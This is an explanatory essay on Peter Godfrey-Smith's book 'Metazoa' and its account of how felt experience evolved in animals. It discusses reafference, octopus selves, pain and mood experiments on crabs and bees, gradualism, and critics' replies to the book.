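# Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Metazoa" and the evolution of animal experience

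## The book and the question it asks

*Metazoa* (2020) is the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's book about how animals came to have felt experience. The title is the zoologist's word for the animal kingdom, which comprises all many-celled animals, from sponges to vertebrates. Godfrey-Smith is a professor of the history and philosophy of science at the University of Sydney and specialises in the philosophy of biology and of mind. He also does fieldwork, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists seven empirical papers, all on octopuses.

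Farrar, Straus and Giroux published the book in New York with the subtitle *Animal Life and the Birth of the Mind*, and William Collins published it in Britain with the subtitle *Animal Minds and the Birth of Consciousness*. In *Review of Peter Godfrey-Smith's Metazoa*, the philosopher Walter Veit (2022) thought the change from "life" to "minds" was unfortunate, because he took the book's central message to be that understanding consciousness must begin with the lives animals lead.

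*Metazoa* is the second of three books. *Other Minds* (2016) was about octopuses and their relatives, whose line split from ours more than half a billion years ago. *Metazoa* covers the whole animal kingdom. Diane Stubbings, in *Gradual evolution*, found that it overlapped too much with the earlier book. *Living on Earth* (2024), which Kirkus Reviews describes as a meditation on how organisms have remade the planet, has a chapter on consciousness but leaves out most of the argument. Godfrey-Smith's *Living On Earth, Online Notes* (2024) refer readers to *Metazoa* and two of his papers for that argument.

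Godfrey-Smith says in *On Animals, Peter Godfrey-Smith on writing Metazoa* (2022) that the book's main goal is to explain how there came to be any experience on this planet. He thinks experience began in the sea and reached the land later. He uses present-day animals as guides, most of them marine, and picks those that mark transitions in the evolution of the mind. A typical chapter combines something he saw while diving (a banded shrimp, two decorator crabs fighting), the animal's biology, and a philosophical problem it raises. A dive can show what a shrimp does with its body and its time, though not that it feels anything. Godfrey-Smith thinks philosophers of mind have paid too little attention to such behavior.

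In the first chapter, Godfrey-Smith asks why it feels like something to be a material being of our broad kind. Without an agreed test, answers about which organisms feel are arbitrary. One person could credit bacteria with a little feeling because they sense chemicals and respond to them, while another could deny feeling to birds because their brains differ from ours. To avoid this, he wants an account of what experience is from which answers about particular animals would follow.

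### Experience, consciousness and sentience

The book's basic concept is felt experience, or subjective experience. The usual explanation, from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", is that a creature has experience if there is something it feels like to be that creature, however faint or simple the feeling. Experience includes more than seeing and hearing. In a 2017 conference talk, *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, Godfrey-Smith gave moods and tiredness as examples of states that feel a certain way without presenting anything in the outside world.

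Many philosophers use "consciousness" for felt experience of any kind, but Godfrey-Smith thinks the word causes trouble. People agree to apply it to even a vague feeling of pleasure or pain, then soon go back to thinking of something rich and human, which makes the problem look harder than it is. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he saw some merit in the older term "qualia", which refers to the felt qualities of mental states. Though awkward, the term left room for a very diffuse feeling in a creature that nobody would ordinarily call conscious.

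*Boundaries of Consideration* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) distinguishes two uses of "sentience". In the broad sense, it means the capacity for any felt experience. In the narrow sense, it means the capacity for experience that includes pain and pleasure, and perhaps other good or bad feelings. An animal could in principle be sentient only in the broad sense, if it experienced its surroundings but nothing ever felt good or bad to it.

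Godfrey-Smith also has doubts about sorting individual mental states into conscious and unconscious ones. Most people would say, for example, that someone who is sitting and writing is not conscious of the chair pressing against them. Godfrey-Smith would rather start with everything going on in the writer's mind at that moment and ask whether the pressure affects how it feels to be that person. A harder seat might slow the writing or sour the writer's mood, in which case the pressure does contribute to the experience.

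Some researchers tie consciousness to the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. If they are right, crabs and octopuses, which have no cortex, may feel nothing. Godfrey-Smith doubts that felt experience needs a cortex, and an argument from the 2017 talk gives part of his reasoning. Human eyes register colour poorly at the edge of the visual field, yet people normally experience colour all the way out, so the brain must be filling some of it in. This could suggest that experience depends on sophisticated construction, which a crab's brain probably can't manage. Godfrey-Smith replies that these capacities give humans the human kind of experience, and that an animal without them may have some other kind. If so, lacking a cortex doesn't rule out experience, but the book still needs a separate argument that crabs feel anything.

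### The explanatory gap and four positions on it

Suppose a neuroscientist knew everything that happens in a brain during a toothache. It would still seem sensible to ask why all of that should hurt. The philosopher Joseph Levine named this problem the explanatory gap in 1983. He contrasted pain with heat. Once we know that heat is the motion of molecules, and how moving molecules do what heat does, we have nothing left to explain. If we learn that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, the hurting still seems unexplained. *Evolving Across the Explanatory Gap* (Godfrey-Smith, 2019) describes the intuition that experience couldn't be "just the physical under another guise".

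Godfrey-Smith is a biological materialist. He holds that experience is a physical activity of certain living things, with nothing added. The philosopher Kristin Andrews, reviewing the book, called this a form of identity theory, in which the activity of a sensing and acting body is a mind, not the cause of one. Stubbings quotes the book's description of the mind as the first-person point of view of a certain kind of living system, "not something conjured up by the workings of that system". An identity theorist therefore doesn't have to explain how the brain produces experience as a separate product. But someone who finds Levine's question compelling can still ask why this activity, among all the activities in nature, should have a first-person side. Godfrey-Smith spends most of the book trying to make that less puzzling.

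The first chapter discusses three rival positions. Dualists hold that mind and matter are different in kind, so a complete physical description of an animal would leave out its experience. Panpsychists think that all matter, even the matter in a table, has some mental aspect. Neutral monists think that mind and matter are two ways in which one basic kind of stuff appears, and that this stuff is itself neither mental nor physical. Godfrey-Smith spends little time refuting these positions. As Veit observes, he concentrates on building a better materialist picture, so the book contains few direct arguments against dualism.

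### Bathybius

Has anyone closed a gap like this before? Godfrey-Smith's first chapter has a story about an earlier one, between matter and life.

In 1857 HMS *Cyclops* took soundings in the North Atlantic, where a telegraph cable was to run, and the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley received samples of the mud. About ten years later he re-examined some that had been kept in alcohol, using a stronger microscope. He found lumps of transparent jelly containing heaps of tiny granules, and could see no nucleus or membrane. In *On Some Organisms Living at Great Depths in the North Atlantic Ocean*, Huxley (1868) carefully separated "questions of fact" from "questions of interpretation". He interpreted the jelly as protoplasm, the living substance of cells, and thought it belonged to a new and very simple organism, which he named *Bathybius haeckelii* after the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel.

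Haeckel had been hoping for something like this. John Dolan (2020) recounts in *The famous and lesser-known illustrations of Thomas Huxley's Bathybius* that Darwin's critics were pointing out that his theory didn't address the origin of life. In 1865 Haeckel wrote to Darwin about another formless blob, which he took for an organism without organs. He thought it at least conceivable that such a jelly could arise from non-living matter, which would help with this problem. A living slime on the deep-sea floor suited the idea well. Haeckel got hold of some deep-sea mud, declared *Bathybius* to be "free protoplasm", and drew it as an amoeba-like creature that looked much more alive than Huxley's three crude sketches.

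Then scientists aboard HMS *Challenger*, which was exploring the world's oceans, couldn't find *Bathybius* in fresh mud. The ship's chemist, John Young Buchanan, found that he could make it by adding alcohol to seawater. It was probably little more than sulphate of lime, which the preserving alcohol had brought out of solution. Huxley reported the finding in *Notes from the "Challenger"* (1875) and called himself "mainly responsible for the mistake, if it be one". Haeckel took longer to give up *Bathybius*, and Dolan found it still in the 1879 edition of Haeckel's popular book on natural history.

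In Godfrey-Smith's view, Huxley and Haeckel were right to expect a bridge between matter and life, but they looked for it in a special living substance, the slime. Later biologists explained life without any such substance. A cell is made of the same kinds of atoms as rocks and seawater, and it is alive because of how those atoms are organised and what they do together.

He takes this as encouragement about the mind, but not as proof. His caution is reasonable, because what needed explaining about life was mostly what organisms do, such as feeding, growing, reproducing and maintaining themselves, and a good enough description of the mechanisms explains those activities. Levine's question remains after the mechanisms have been described. Still, the history of biology shows that people can be wrong about which gaps in explanation will never close, and that the answer may lie in how ordinary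 materials are arranged when everyone is looking for an extra ingredient.

### Aristotle, Descartes and the computer

Godfrey-Smith describes two traditions of thinking about how life and mind are related. Aristotle saw them as continuous. Plants feed and grow, animals also sense and move, humans also reason, and he counted all of these as activities of soul. In the seventeenth century, Descartes separated life from mind. He treated living bodies, including those of animals, as machines, and attributed thought to an immaterial soul.

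Godfrey-Smith leans towards Aristotle on this point because he thinks mind grew out of life. He also remarks that computing brought many materialists surprisingly close to Descartes. They reject an immaterial soul, but if a mind is something like a program, and a brain is the hardware that happens to run it, then being alive has little to do with having a mind, as Descartes also thought. His later doubts about artificial minds start from here.

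### The animal family tree

The order in which animal groups branched off matters for the rest of this report. Godfrey-Smith summarized it in a 2017 talk, warning that all the dates are controversial. Biologists disagree less about the order than about the dates.

Animals arose roughly 700 to 900 million years ago. An early fork separated sponges, which have no nervous system, from nearly all other animals, though comb jellies may have branched off before sponges did. A later fork separated the cnidarians, which are jellyfish, corals and anemones, from the bilaterians, which have a left and a right side as well as a top and a bottom. Nearly all the animals on both sides of that fork have nervous systems, which may have evolved once or perhaps twice.

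The bilaterians then divided in two. One branch, the protostomes, includes the arthropods (insects, spiders, crabs, shrimps) and the molluscs (snails, octopuses). The other, the deuterostomes, includes the vertebrates and, less obviously, starfish. Many of these splits probably happened in the Ediacaran period, 635 to 540 million years ago, when many animals lived fixed in place or drifted, and a few probably crawled and grazed on mats of microbes. Legs, claws and sophisticated eyes appear in the Cambrian, from 540 million years ago.

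Godfrey-Smith says there is no evolutionary scale, though people still ask where on it consciousness began. A coral alive today has as long an evolutionary history as a person does, and our ancestors were not modern corals. So when he uses a living animal as a guide to an early stage, he is illustrating a kind of body and behavior. How closely the real ancestor resembled that animal has to be established with evidence.

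The tree also bears on how often experience arose. Arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopod molluscs, especially octopuses, evolved complex, active bodies with large nervous systems. Their last common ancestor was probably a simple, worm-like creature. If experience needs a complex body and brain, it probably began at least three times, but if a simple worm could already have had a trace of it, it may have begun only once. Godfrey-Smith leans towards the view that experience comes in degrees, which makes its origins harder to count.

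### What kind of argument this is

Veit describes the chapters as an attempt to fit pieces of a puzzle together. He says they don't aim at a theory of consciousness, and warns that readers who want one will be dissatisfied. In his view, Godfrey-Smith is building a very general picture of how matter and mind could be related, to show that biological materialism makes sense and to narrow the explanatory gap in several ways at once. He counts the diving as part of the argument and likens it to Darwin's natural history. Veit isn't a detached judge, since his curriculum vitae (2023) lists Godfrey-Smith as the secondary adviser on his doctoral thesis.

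Veit reports the obvious complaint that the book is speculative and makes few firm commitments or precise predictions. He answers that Godfrey-Smith only set out to show that understanding animal life properly changes how we think about consciousness. That is fair as a description of the aim, but a picture this general is hard to test as a whole, so a reader has to check it piece by piece against the evidence on particular animals. Veit compares Godfrey-Smith to the zoologist Donald Griffin, who called in the 1970s for a science of animal minds. Griffin's contemporaries also found him too speculative, and his programme made almost no progress for decades before the field caught up.

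Susan Fitzpatrick (2021), in *The Humbling Complexity of the Hard Problem*, makes a stronger case for the historical method. She was dissatisfied with books on consciousness by prominent neuroscientists. These books start from the full human form of consciousness, which evolved late, and so tell "a tale that begins at the end". They also tend to slide from consciousness to perception and attention, which are easier to study in a laboratory. Godfrey-Smith asks how consciousness came to be, and Fitzpatrick thinks this keeps him from looking for, and claiming to find, consciousness in one small part of the brain. She also noticed that his book about animal consciousness dwells on the much broader question of what being alive means.

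## How sensing and action produced a self

Godfrey-Smith begins his account of the self with single cells, before animals evolved. A membrane separates a cell from its surroundings, and the cell controls which charged atoms cross the membrane. The cell can therefore hold a charge and change it quickly. According to David Herman's review of *Metazoa*, Godfrey-Smith counts cells as selves because of how they control this electrical activity. Cells also sense and respond to what is around them. Andrews, in The Philosophers' Magazine, takes this to be the book's first stage of mind, which doesn't yet include the perspective that experience needs.

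A body made of many cells has to regain the unity of a single cell. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021) point out in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* that a single cell is compact enough to act as a whole without much coordination between its parts, while a large clump of cells is not.

Sponges can sense and act a little without nerves or muscles. They live by pumping water through internal canals and filtering out food. Some can send an electrical pulse through the whole body, and some contract in a coordinated way. The freshwater sponge *Ephydatia muelleri* "sneezes", squeezing its canals in a wave to expel clumps of waste. Cells near the sponge's outlet may trigger these contractions when they detect a drop in the current. The sponge produces that current itself, so it is already monitoring the effects of its own activity.

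Cnidarians, such as corals and jellyfish, have nerves and muscle. Large sheets of their cells can contract and relax together, so a coral polyp can close like a hand and a jellyfish can swim. The writer Tommy Blanchard (2026) notes in *Animal Life and the Birth of the Mind* that a jellyfish would just flail in place if each part acted independently. Godfrey-Smith draws here on the philosopher Fred Keijzer's work on early nervous systems. Keijzer stresses their role in getting the parts of a body to move together in the first place, whereas people usually think of a nervous system as taking in information from the senses and sending instructions to the muscles.

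The book pairs this new power of action with sensing. Godfrey-Smith describes agency as "by-me-ness", or "a matter of doing, trying, initiating", and subjectivity as "for-me-ness", or how things seem to the animal. He thinks sensing exists to control action, so he expects the two to evolve together, though not in lockstep. A new kind of action can appear while the senses are still simple and then change what is worth sensing. Cnidarians fit this fairly well. Swimming jellyfish have gravity sensors around the rim of the bell, and some have good eyes, while polyps that stay in one place have simpler senses. One such polyp, *Hydra*, has several separate nerve networks for different behaviors.

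The banded shrimp, an arthropod, has eyes that form images, can handle objects and moves fast. Godfrey-Smith thinks scavenging and then predation drove the evolution of these traits in the Cambrian. The traits made integration more pressing, because an animal's legs shouldn't carry it away while its claws are holding food. An arthropod can also easily mistake its own movements for outside events. When a feeler touches something, either the feeler or the other thing may have moved, and with so many limbs, the other thing may be part of the same animal. Blanchard retells a story from the book about a shrimp that grabbed enthusiastically at one of its own limbs before seeming to realise its mistake, though we can't tell from the story what the shrimp felt.

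### Reafference

In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt gave the name "reafference" to the effects that an animal's own actions have on its senses. Effects from outside causes are "exafference". The same sense organ can register both, so the animal needs a way to tell them apart.

When a shrimp turns left, the image of its surroundings sweeps across its eyes even though the surroundings haven't moved. Its nervous system can account for this by sending its visual circuits a copy of the command it sends to the muscles. Those circuits can use the copy to predict how far the image should shift. They subtract the prediction from the shift that the eyes register, and the animal treats whatever remains as a change in the world.

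Here is the arithmetic in a made-up case. The image of some object shifts by 12 degrees, and the animal's own turn predicts a shift of 10:

12° sensed − 10° predicted = 2° assigned to the world

The object has probably moved a little. If the animal had been still, it would have attributed all 12 degrees to movement outside itself. If it had wrongly predicted a shift of 8 degrees, it would have registered 4 degrees of outside movement when only 2 had occurred.

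To predict well how its own movement will affect its senses, an animal has to account for its body's momentum as well as the commands it sends to its muscles. Fish detect moving water with the lateral line, a system of sensory canals, but their own swimming also stirs the water. In tethered zebrafish, the sensory nerves of the lateral line become less active when the motor nerves fire as if the fish were swimming. This reduction can continue while a fish glides, after the swimming commands have stopped, because its moving body still disturbs the water.

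Some animals can do part of the sorting without a copy. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* has flow sensors at the tip of its head. The shape of its body keeps the water around some of them still as the larva swims, so they probably pick up outside currents but miss the flow the larva creates.

Jékely and colleagues therefore think reafference is almost unavoidable in anything that both senses and acts, and that the copied command, which they call a corollary discharge, evolved later. Biologists know of corollary discharges only in bilaterians. Jellyfish may do without them because they have only a few routine movements, or they may have them somewhere nobody has looked.

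The same paper introduces the term "body-self" for the organisation that lets a many-celled animal sense and act as one unit. A body-self requires movement and senses that respond to that movement, but not a brain or thoughts about oneself. An animal can have a body-self to a greater or lesser degree. The three authors say an animal has a self in a richer sense when its nerves actively mark the difference between what it did and what merely happened.

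### From a self to a subject

None of this involves feeling yet. Godfrey-Smith uses the idea of a point of view to connect it to feeling. An animal that distinguishes its own actions from other events registers the world in relation to itself, for example as a shadow coming towards it or food within its reach. He says that such an animal has a point of view and acts from it, because its next move depends on how things seem from there. In an interview in Nautilus, *Motion Made Minds*, he said that animals act from points of view and that points of view are "the origins of action".

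A creature that perceives and acts in this way is a subject. In the book's words, "the evolution of animal agency brings with it the origin of subjects". In his 2017 talk, Godfrey-Smith drew on Nagel to connect subjects to experience. Nagel thought the main problem was to explain how a subjective point of view could be part of the natural world, and a biological theory of subjects would explain that. Experience would then be some of what goes on in such an animal, as the animal undergoes it.

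The last step of this argument, from sorting self from other to having experience, is easier to doubt than the rest. A drone can correct its camera image for its own motion, but few people think drones feel anything. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and some form a circuit that tracks the worm's own head movements. If sorting self from other were enough for experience, the worm would have experience and the drone might too.

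*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (2021) proposes that the copied motor command turns mere sensing into felt sensation. On this view, the mechanism needs at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and a third neuron to connect them, so even a very small nervous system could have felt sensation.

In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) reports the philosopher Peter Carruthers's more direct objection to the idea of a point of view. Carruthers thinks that in one sense, having a point of view only means taking in some things and missing others, which unconscious perception also does. His main example is the dorsal stream, a visual pathway in the human brain that helps guide actions such as reaching and, in his view, works unconsciously. If unconscious vision has a point of view, then a point of view can't be what makes vision felt.

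Godfrey-Smith replies that the people in these experiments are awake and conscious of something. The experiments may show that a person can do various tasks unconsciously, one at a time, while conscious of something else. It doesn't follow that a creature could do all of them at once and feel nothing. He also doubts that some familiar examples are unconscious. Drivers sometimes "come to" and find that they have covered miles while thinking about something else, but he thinks the road was part of their experience all along, as the chair was for the writer.

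This reply stops Carruthers from inferring that simple animals feel nothing. But like the reply about the cortex, it gives no reason to think that they feel something.

Godfrey-Smith doesn't claim that the sorting is enough. In the 2017 talk he listed it alongside complex senses, evaluation and the integration of information. He wasn't sure how these fit together, which mattered most, or whether they matter in every form or only in complex ones. *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (Godfrey-Smith, 2024) ties experience to nervous systems that produce subjectivity through network interactions combined with large-scale dynamic patterns, such as brain rhythms. On this view, a drone could do the subtraction perfectly and still lack most of what experience requires.

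### How many selves does an octopus have?

The argument so far has assumed one self per body, but octopuses make that hard to take for granted. According to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022), an octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog. Three-fifths are in the arms, nearly 40 million per arm, while the central brain has only 45 to 50 million. About 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, optic lobes and arms, which is very few for so many neurons.

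The octopus's brain seems to select a general behavior and leave the details to the arms. According to *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* (2022), a severed arm can still reach, probe, grip with its suckers and recoil from harmful stimuli. This local control doesn't by itself make the arm a second self, since the spinal cord of a vertebrate can also run walking movements and reflexes with little help from the brain.

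Octopus arms complicate reafference. In *Octopus experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2019) imagines arms that wander and touch things in ways the central brain can't predict. If the brain didn't command a movement, it presumably has no copy of the command to subtract from what the arm senses, so a touch that the octopus caused may register as an outside event.

*Metazoa* considers three ways of counting the selves in an octopus. On the first, labelled 1, the octopus is a single self and the arms are parts of it. On 1+8, there is a main self in the brain and a smaller one in each arm. On 1+1, there is a main self in the brain and a second in the network that links the arms. Godfrey-Smith had already expressed doubts about 1+1 in 2019, because the arm network may be large enough for a self but isn't integrated enough. He also suspected that a single arm's activity was too simple to amount to a centre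 of experience.

Godfrey-Smith compares octopuses with split-brain patients. To stop epileptic seizures from spreading, surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter shows different things on the left and right, the patient can say what was on the right and draw what was on the left, but not the other way round. Some philosophers conclude that the patient has two minds. Others think the patient has two minds only during the experiment, or always has a single mind that switches between the halves.

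Godfrey-Smith explores the idea that the octopus combines fast switching with partial unity. The arms have a "glimmer of autonomy" while they explore, and lose it when the octopus has to act as a whole, for instance to jet away. The number of selves might then change from moment to moment. Partial unity means that two subjects could have some experiences in common. They might share a single pain, as Joe Gottlieb explains in *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds*.

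*Cephalopods, Split-Brains and Siamese Twins* (2020), a blog reply to Godfrey-Smith, rejects this, arguing that "a feeler cannot feel another feeler's feeling" and that two feelers could at most have similar feelings at the same time. A materialist can answer that if a pain is activity in some piece of nervous tissue, and two larger systems overlap there, the pain could belong to both. But nobody has shown that an octopus contains two such systems.

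Gottlieb, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, puts the probability that octopuses normally contain nine subjects at no more than 2.5 per cent. He argues that an arm's reactions aren't good evidence of feeling, since the legs of people with complete spinal cord injuries still pull back from stimuli the people can't feel. His figure is a personal judgment and depends on his assumption that each animal has one subject unless there is good evidence for more.

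### Testing a single arm

Tamar Gutnick and her colleagues tested how much the brain is involved in controlling a single octopus arm. *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, from OIST, the Okinawa institute where she had worked, describes the experiment. An octopus put one arm into an opaque Y-shaped tube, so it could see neither the arm nor the food. Both branches held food, but a net blocked it in the wrong branch. Five of six octopuses learned whether to go left or right. Another six had to choose between a rough branch and a smooth one, regardless of side, and five of them learned.

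Once the octopuses had learned the maze, they could solve it with arms they hadn't used in it before. This is the most telling result, because anything a single arm had learned could have reached the other arms only through some shared system. Gutnick concluded that an octopus has "one brain and eight very clever arms". The first maze experiment also showed that the brain gets some information about how an arm is moving, which Godfrey-Smith had treated as an open question in 2019.

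The results are evidence against the view that the eight arms learn independently. They are less of a problem for the idea of switching, because an octopus working for food is probably paying attention, and that is when Godfrey-Smith would expect central control. Control may be less central when the arms explore unsupervised. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* (2025) describes how octopuses felt around inside a dome for a hidden object, often with three to five arms at once, and suggests that the arms' own nerves may control the sweeping movements.

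Godfrey-Smith uses fish as the contrasting case. A fish has an integrated nervous system with a brain in its head, and its body moves as a unit. Its main tool is its jaw, so it has to move its whole body to grab something. Godfrey-Smith suggests that land vertebrates, including us, inherited their unity from fish ancestors. But the degree of unity varies among vertebrates. Gottlieb notes that birds normally live in something close to the split-brain condition.

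### Plants as communities

Godfrey-Smith also suggests that plants have less of a self than bees or octopuses, because a plant is partly a community. Andrews thinks this is inconsistent, because humans are also communities, made up of cells that Godfrey-Smith himself calls selves and the microbes that live in and on us. She calls it anthropocentric to count this against plants but not people, and she doesn't see why a plant's physical organisation should rule out subjectivity.

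She is right that having many living parts can't be what separates plants from animals. But Godfrey-Smith could better distinguish them by how closely their parts work together in sensing and acting. Jékely and colleagues apply that standard to animals, and accept that in colonial animals selfhood is divided between the colony and its members. A human is a community of cells, but those cells share a nervous system and move as one body. A stand of aspens has nothing comparable, so Godfrey-Smith can say it has less of a self without applying a double standard.

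The standard favours animals because the three authors devised it for bodies that move. A shoot that bends towards the light changes how the light falls on it, which is a slow kind of reafference. By Godfrey-Smith's reasoning, then, plants may have a small degree of self, and a low score on this standard can't show that they feel nothing.

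## Which animals feel, and to what degree

An animal could have a point of view without anything feeling good or bad to it. Godfrey-Smith therefore distinguishes sensory experience, such as seeing a flower, from evaluative experience, such as pain, fear or pleasure. People usually have both at once. In *Varieties of Subjectivity* (2020) he asked whether one evolved first, or whether an animal can't easily have one without the other.

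Godfrey-Smith thought flying insects might sense their surroundings without evaluating what happens to them as good or bad. A bee steers through complicated spaces and keeps track of its own movement, but insects often seem indifferent to injury. Slugs and snails seemed to him to be the reverse, because most have poor senses, yet a bad event can change their behavior for a long time.

Andrews, in The Philosophers' Magazine, probably overstated the book's conclusion in taking it to be that evaluating was the first kind of experience. Veit holds that view, and he treats Godfrey-Smith as a challenger to it, because an insect with only sensory experience would count against it. In his 2021 paper on gradualism, Godfrey-Smith sets pleasure and pain aside and explains the beginnings of experience through action, sensing and the activity of nervous systems.

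### Crabs and bees

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells. Robert Elwood and his colleagues gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells to see when they would leave. According to Veit, the crabs' response depended on how good the shell was and whether there were signs of a predator nearby. A simple reflex would drive a crab out at a given level of shock regardless of the shell's quality. These crabs seemed to weigh the shock against what they would lose by escaping it, which researchers call a motivational trade-off.

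Matilda Gibbons and her colleagues found a similar trade-off in bumblebees in 2022. They offered the bees coloured feeders and heated some of the feeders to 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the cool ones held equally rich sugar water, but used the hot ones more as the sugar water in the cool ones got weaker. They relied on what they had learned about the colours, so the choice wasn't just a reaction to touching something hot. Godfrey-Smith says the result isn't decisive and doesn't apply to all insects, but he now takes the idea of a gap in insects' evaluative experience less seriously than he used to.

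In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, Brown and Birch discuss the nematode *C. elegans*, which also makes simple trade-offs, but through a mechanism that is plausibly too simple for conscious experience. They conclude that both the kind of trade-off and the nervous system behind it matter. By that standard, the bees are better evidence than the worm because they compared remembered options.

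Other experiments tested for something closer to a mood. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and her colleagues taught honeybees that one smell meant sugar and another meant bitter quinine. They shook some of the bees, as a predator raiding the hive might, and then offered mixtures of the two smells. The shaken bees were more likely to refuse a mixture that resembled the bitter smell. In 2016 Clint Perry and his colleagues tested for the opposite effect in bumblebees. Those that had just been given an unexpected drop of sugar water were quicker to approach an ambiguous cue.

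Researchers call these patterns in the bees' choices pessimistic and optimistic biases, though a bee's expectations could shift without the bee feeling anything. Still, one event changed how the bees responded to something else, which is what a mood does in people.

### Feeling bad without human pain

As Andrews explains in The Philosophers' Magazine, Godfrey-Smith thinks an animal may have unpleasant experiences that suit its own body and way of life. He doesn't infer that bees feel pain as people do. Bees with tight clips on their legs don't seek out morphine, and sharks don't nurse their wounds, but both could still feel bad in some other way. An adult insect often has a short life and usually can't regrow a leg, so it would gain little by resting an injured one.

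*Metazoa* overstates the evidence that insects do not tend their injuries. Godfrey-Smith wrote that they had "never been observed tending and grooming injuries", relying on a 1984 review by Craig Eisemann and colleagues. Veit found that the review mentions cockroaches grooming a puncture in the abdomen, and Godfrey-Smith has since acknowledged the error.

A 2024 experiment by Gibbons and colleagues makes the book's claim even harder to defend. They touched bumblebees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65°C. For the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees touched with an unheated probe did. The grooming could be a reflex, and a brief touch isn't a lasting wound. But it is no longer possible to argue that insects feel no pain on the grounds that they never attend to a damaged part of the body.

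Many insects also change a great deal during their lives. Fruit fly larvae, which see with only 12 light-sensitive cells, become more sensitive after harm. Adults can fly and see far better, but they often carry on despite severe damage. Veit reports Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that larvae may have richer evaluative experience and adults richer sensory experience. If so, a single fly could have different kinds of experience at different stages.

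### Slugs, snails and sleeping animals

Most of the evidence on slugs and snails comes from *Aplysia*, a genus of large sea slugs. When researchers paired the smell of shrimp with an electric shock, the animals later froze at the smell alone and stopped feeding. While the smell was present, a light touch that would otherwise have mattered little made them withdraw or try to escape. Shocks can also leave slugs and snails more sensitive in general, a state that Godfrey-Smith describes as anxious and mood-like.

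The biologist Terry Walters, whose work Godfrey-Smith relies on, is more cautious about calling these animals sentient. Their nervous systems are small, and a lasting change in sensitivity may need only a few altered connections between cells. In a passage from the book that Veit quotes, Godfrey-Smith credits most gastropods, the group that includes slugs and snails, with a "sliver of the features that make for experience in us".

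The book also compares large sea slugs with small ones. A big *Aplysia* moves in something like a gallop, and it is hard to watch one without thinking that it feels something. Small slugs with very similar nervous systems don't give people that impression. Godfrey-Smith suspects that the difference lies partly in the observer, since a small, slow animal might look quite different enlarged and speeded up. That is a fair reason not to deny experience to slow animals, or grant it to fast ones, because of how they look.

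In the last chapter, Godfrey-Smith turns to what brains do when they aren't responding to the world, as in human dreams. According to Herman, the book reviews evidence of similar "offline" processing in rats and cephalopods during sleep that resembles REM sleep, the stage in which people have vivid dreams. Godfrey-Smith takes this as another likeness between human minds and those of other animals. Such processing would mean that a rat or a cuttlefish can do more than react to what is in front of it. It doesn't show that either animal dreams, because a brain might rehearse past events to strengthen memories without any experience.

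### The argument for gradualism

These animals don't divide neatly into those that feel and those that don't. Godfrey-Smith thinks we should expect this, for reasons that can be set out in four steps:

1. Sensing, behavior and nervous systems evolved gradually.
2. Experience is a physical activity of such systems, with nothing added.
3. So experience probably arose gradually, through stages at which it was partly present and partly absent.
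4. Some animals alive today may therefore have it only partly.

The third step doesn't necessarily follow. Water cools gradually but freezes at a definite point, and nervous systems might have crossed a similar threshold. Godfrey-Smith accepts this possibility, but he objects to the idea that experience began suddenly while the biology changed smoothly, because something other than the biology would then seem to be responsible. A materialist who thinks experience began suddenly therefore has to identify an equally sudden physical change.

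The fourth step is weaker than the third, because animals with intermediate stages of experience may have died out. Godfrey-Smith himself mentions that no living animal has half a nervous system, although nervous systems almost certainly evolved in stages.

Weak gradualists think that some animals have richer experience than others, but that there is still a definite fact about whether each animal has any. Godfrey-Smith compares this view to hopping onto an escalator, with an abrupt start followed by a gradual rise. He is a strong gradualist, and thinks there may be no sharp line between having experience and having none.

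Godfrey-Smith thinks experience comes in degrees, but he doesn't mean that every animal has a score. He compares experience with biological complexity, which also comes in degrees even though nobody can name the second most complex organism. One organism may have an elaborate body and another an elaborate life cycle. Similarly, an octopus might exceed a bee in one respect and fall short of it in another.

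### Can an animal be a little bit conscious?

Some philosophers think strong gradualism makes no sense. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in 2016 that a creature is conscious if it has a subjective point of view, and that it either has one or doesn't, just as a country either is or isn't a member of the United Nations. In their view, a sedated person may be conscious of less than someone who is wide awake, but that doesn't make them less conscious.

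Godfrey-Smith replies that a point of view can be more or less definite, since the abilities that make it up come in degrees. He also distrusts our intuitions about which animals feel, and thinks ordinary language encourages them. Talk of the lights being on, or of there being "something" it is like to be a bat, suggests that the answer must be yes or no. People could once have said the same about life. Then biologists studied viruses, which have some features of living things and lack others, and found it more useful to describe those features than to insist on an answer.

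The comparison with viruses helps, but it doesn't answer the hardest part of the objection. A faint pain is still a pain. Waking slowly from sleep, a common image for gradualism, illustrates only the weak form, because a drowsy person definitely feels something. Strong gradualism requires an animal for which it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that it feels anything, and nobody can imagine being such an animal. This may only be a limit of imagination, but it is a difficulty that the virus case doesn't have, since we can say exactly what a virus has and lacks.

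A materialist may have to accept that there is no sharp line between animals that feel and animals that don't. If the relevant biology changed in tiny steps, such a line would separate a parent from its almost identical offspring.

### LeDoux's much narrower view

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on emotion, told an equally long evolutionary story in *The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Both he and Godfrey-Smith are writing about felt experience, but LeDoux thinks we should assume an animal's behavior is unconscious until there is proof otherwise. He is sure of consciousness only in humans, though he allows that other mammals and perhaps birds may have a simple form of it.

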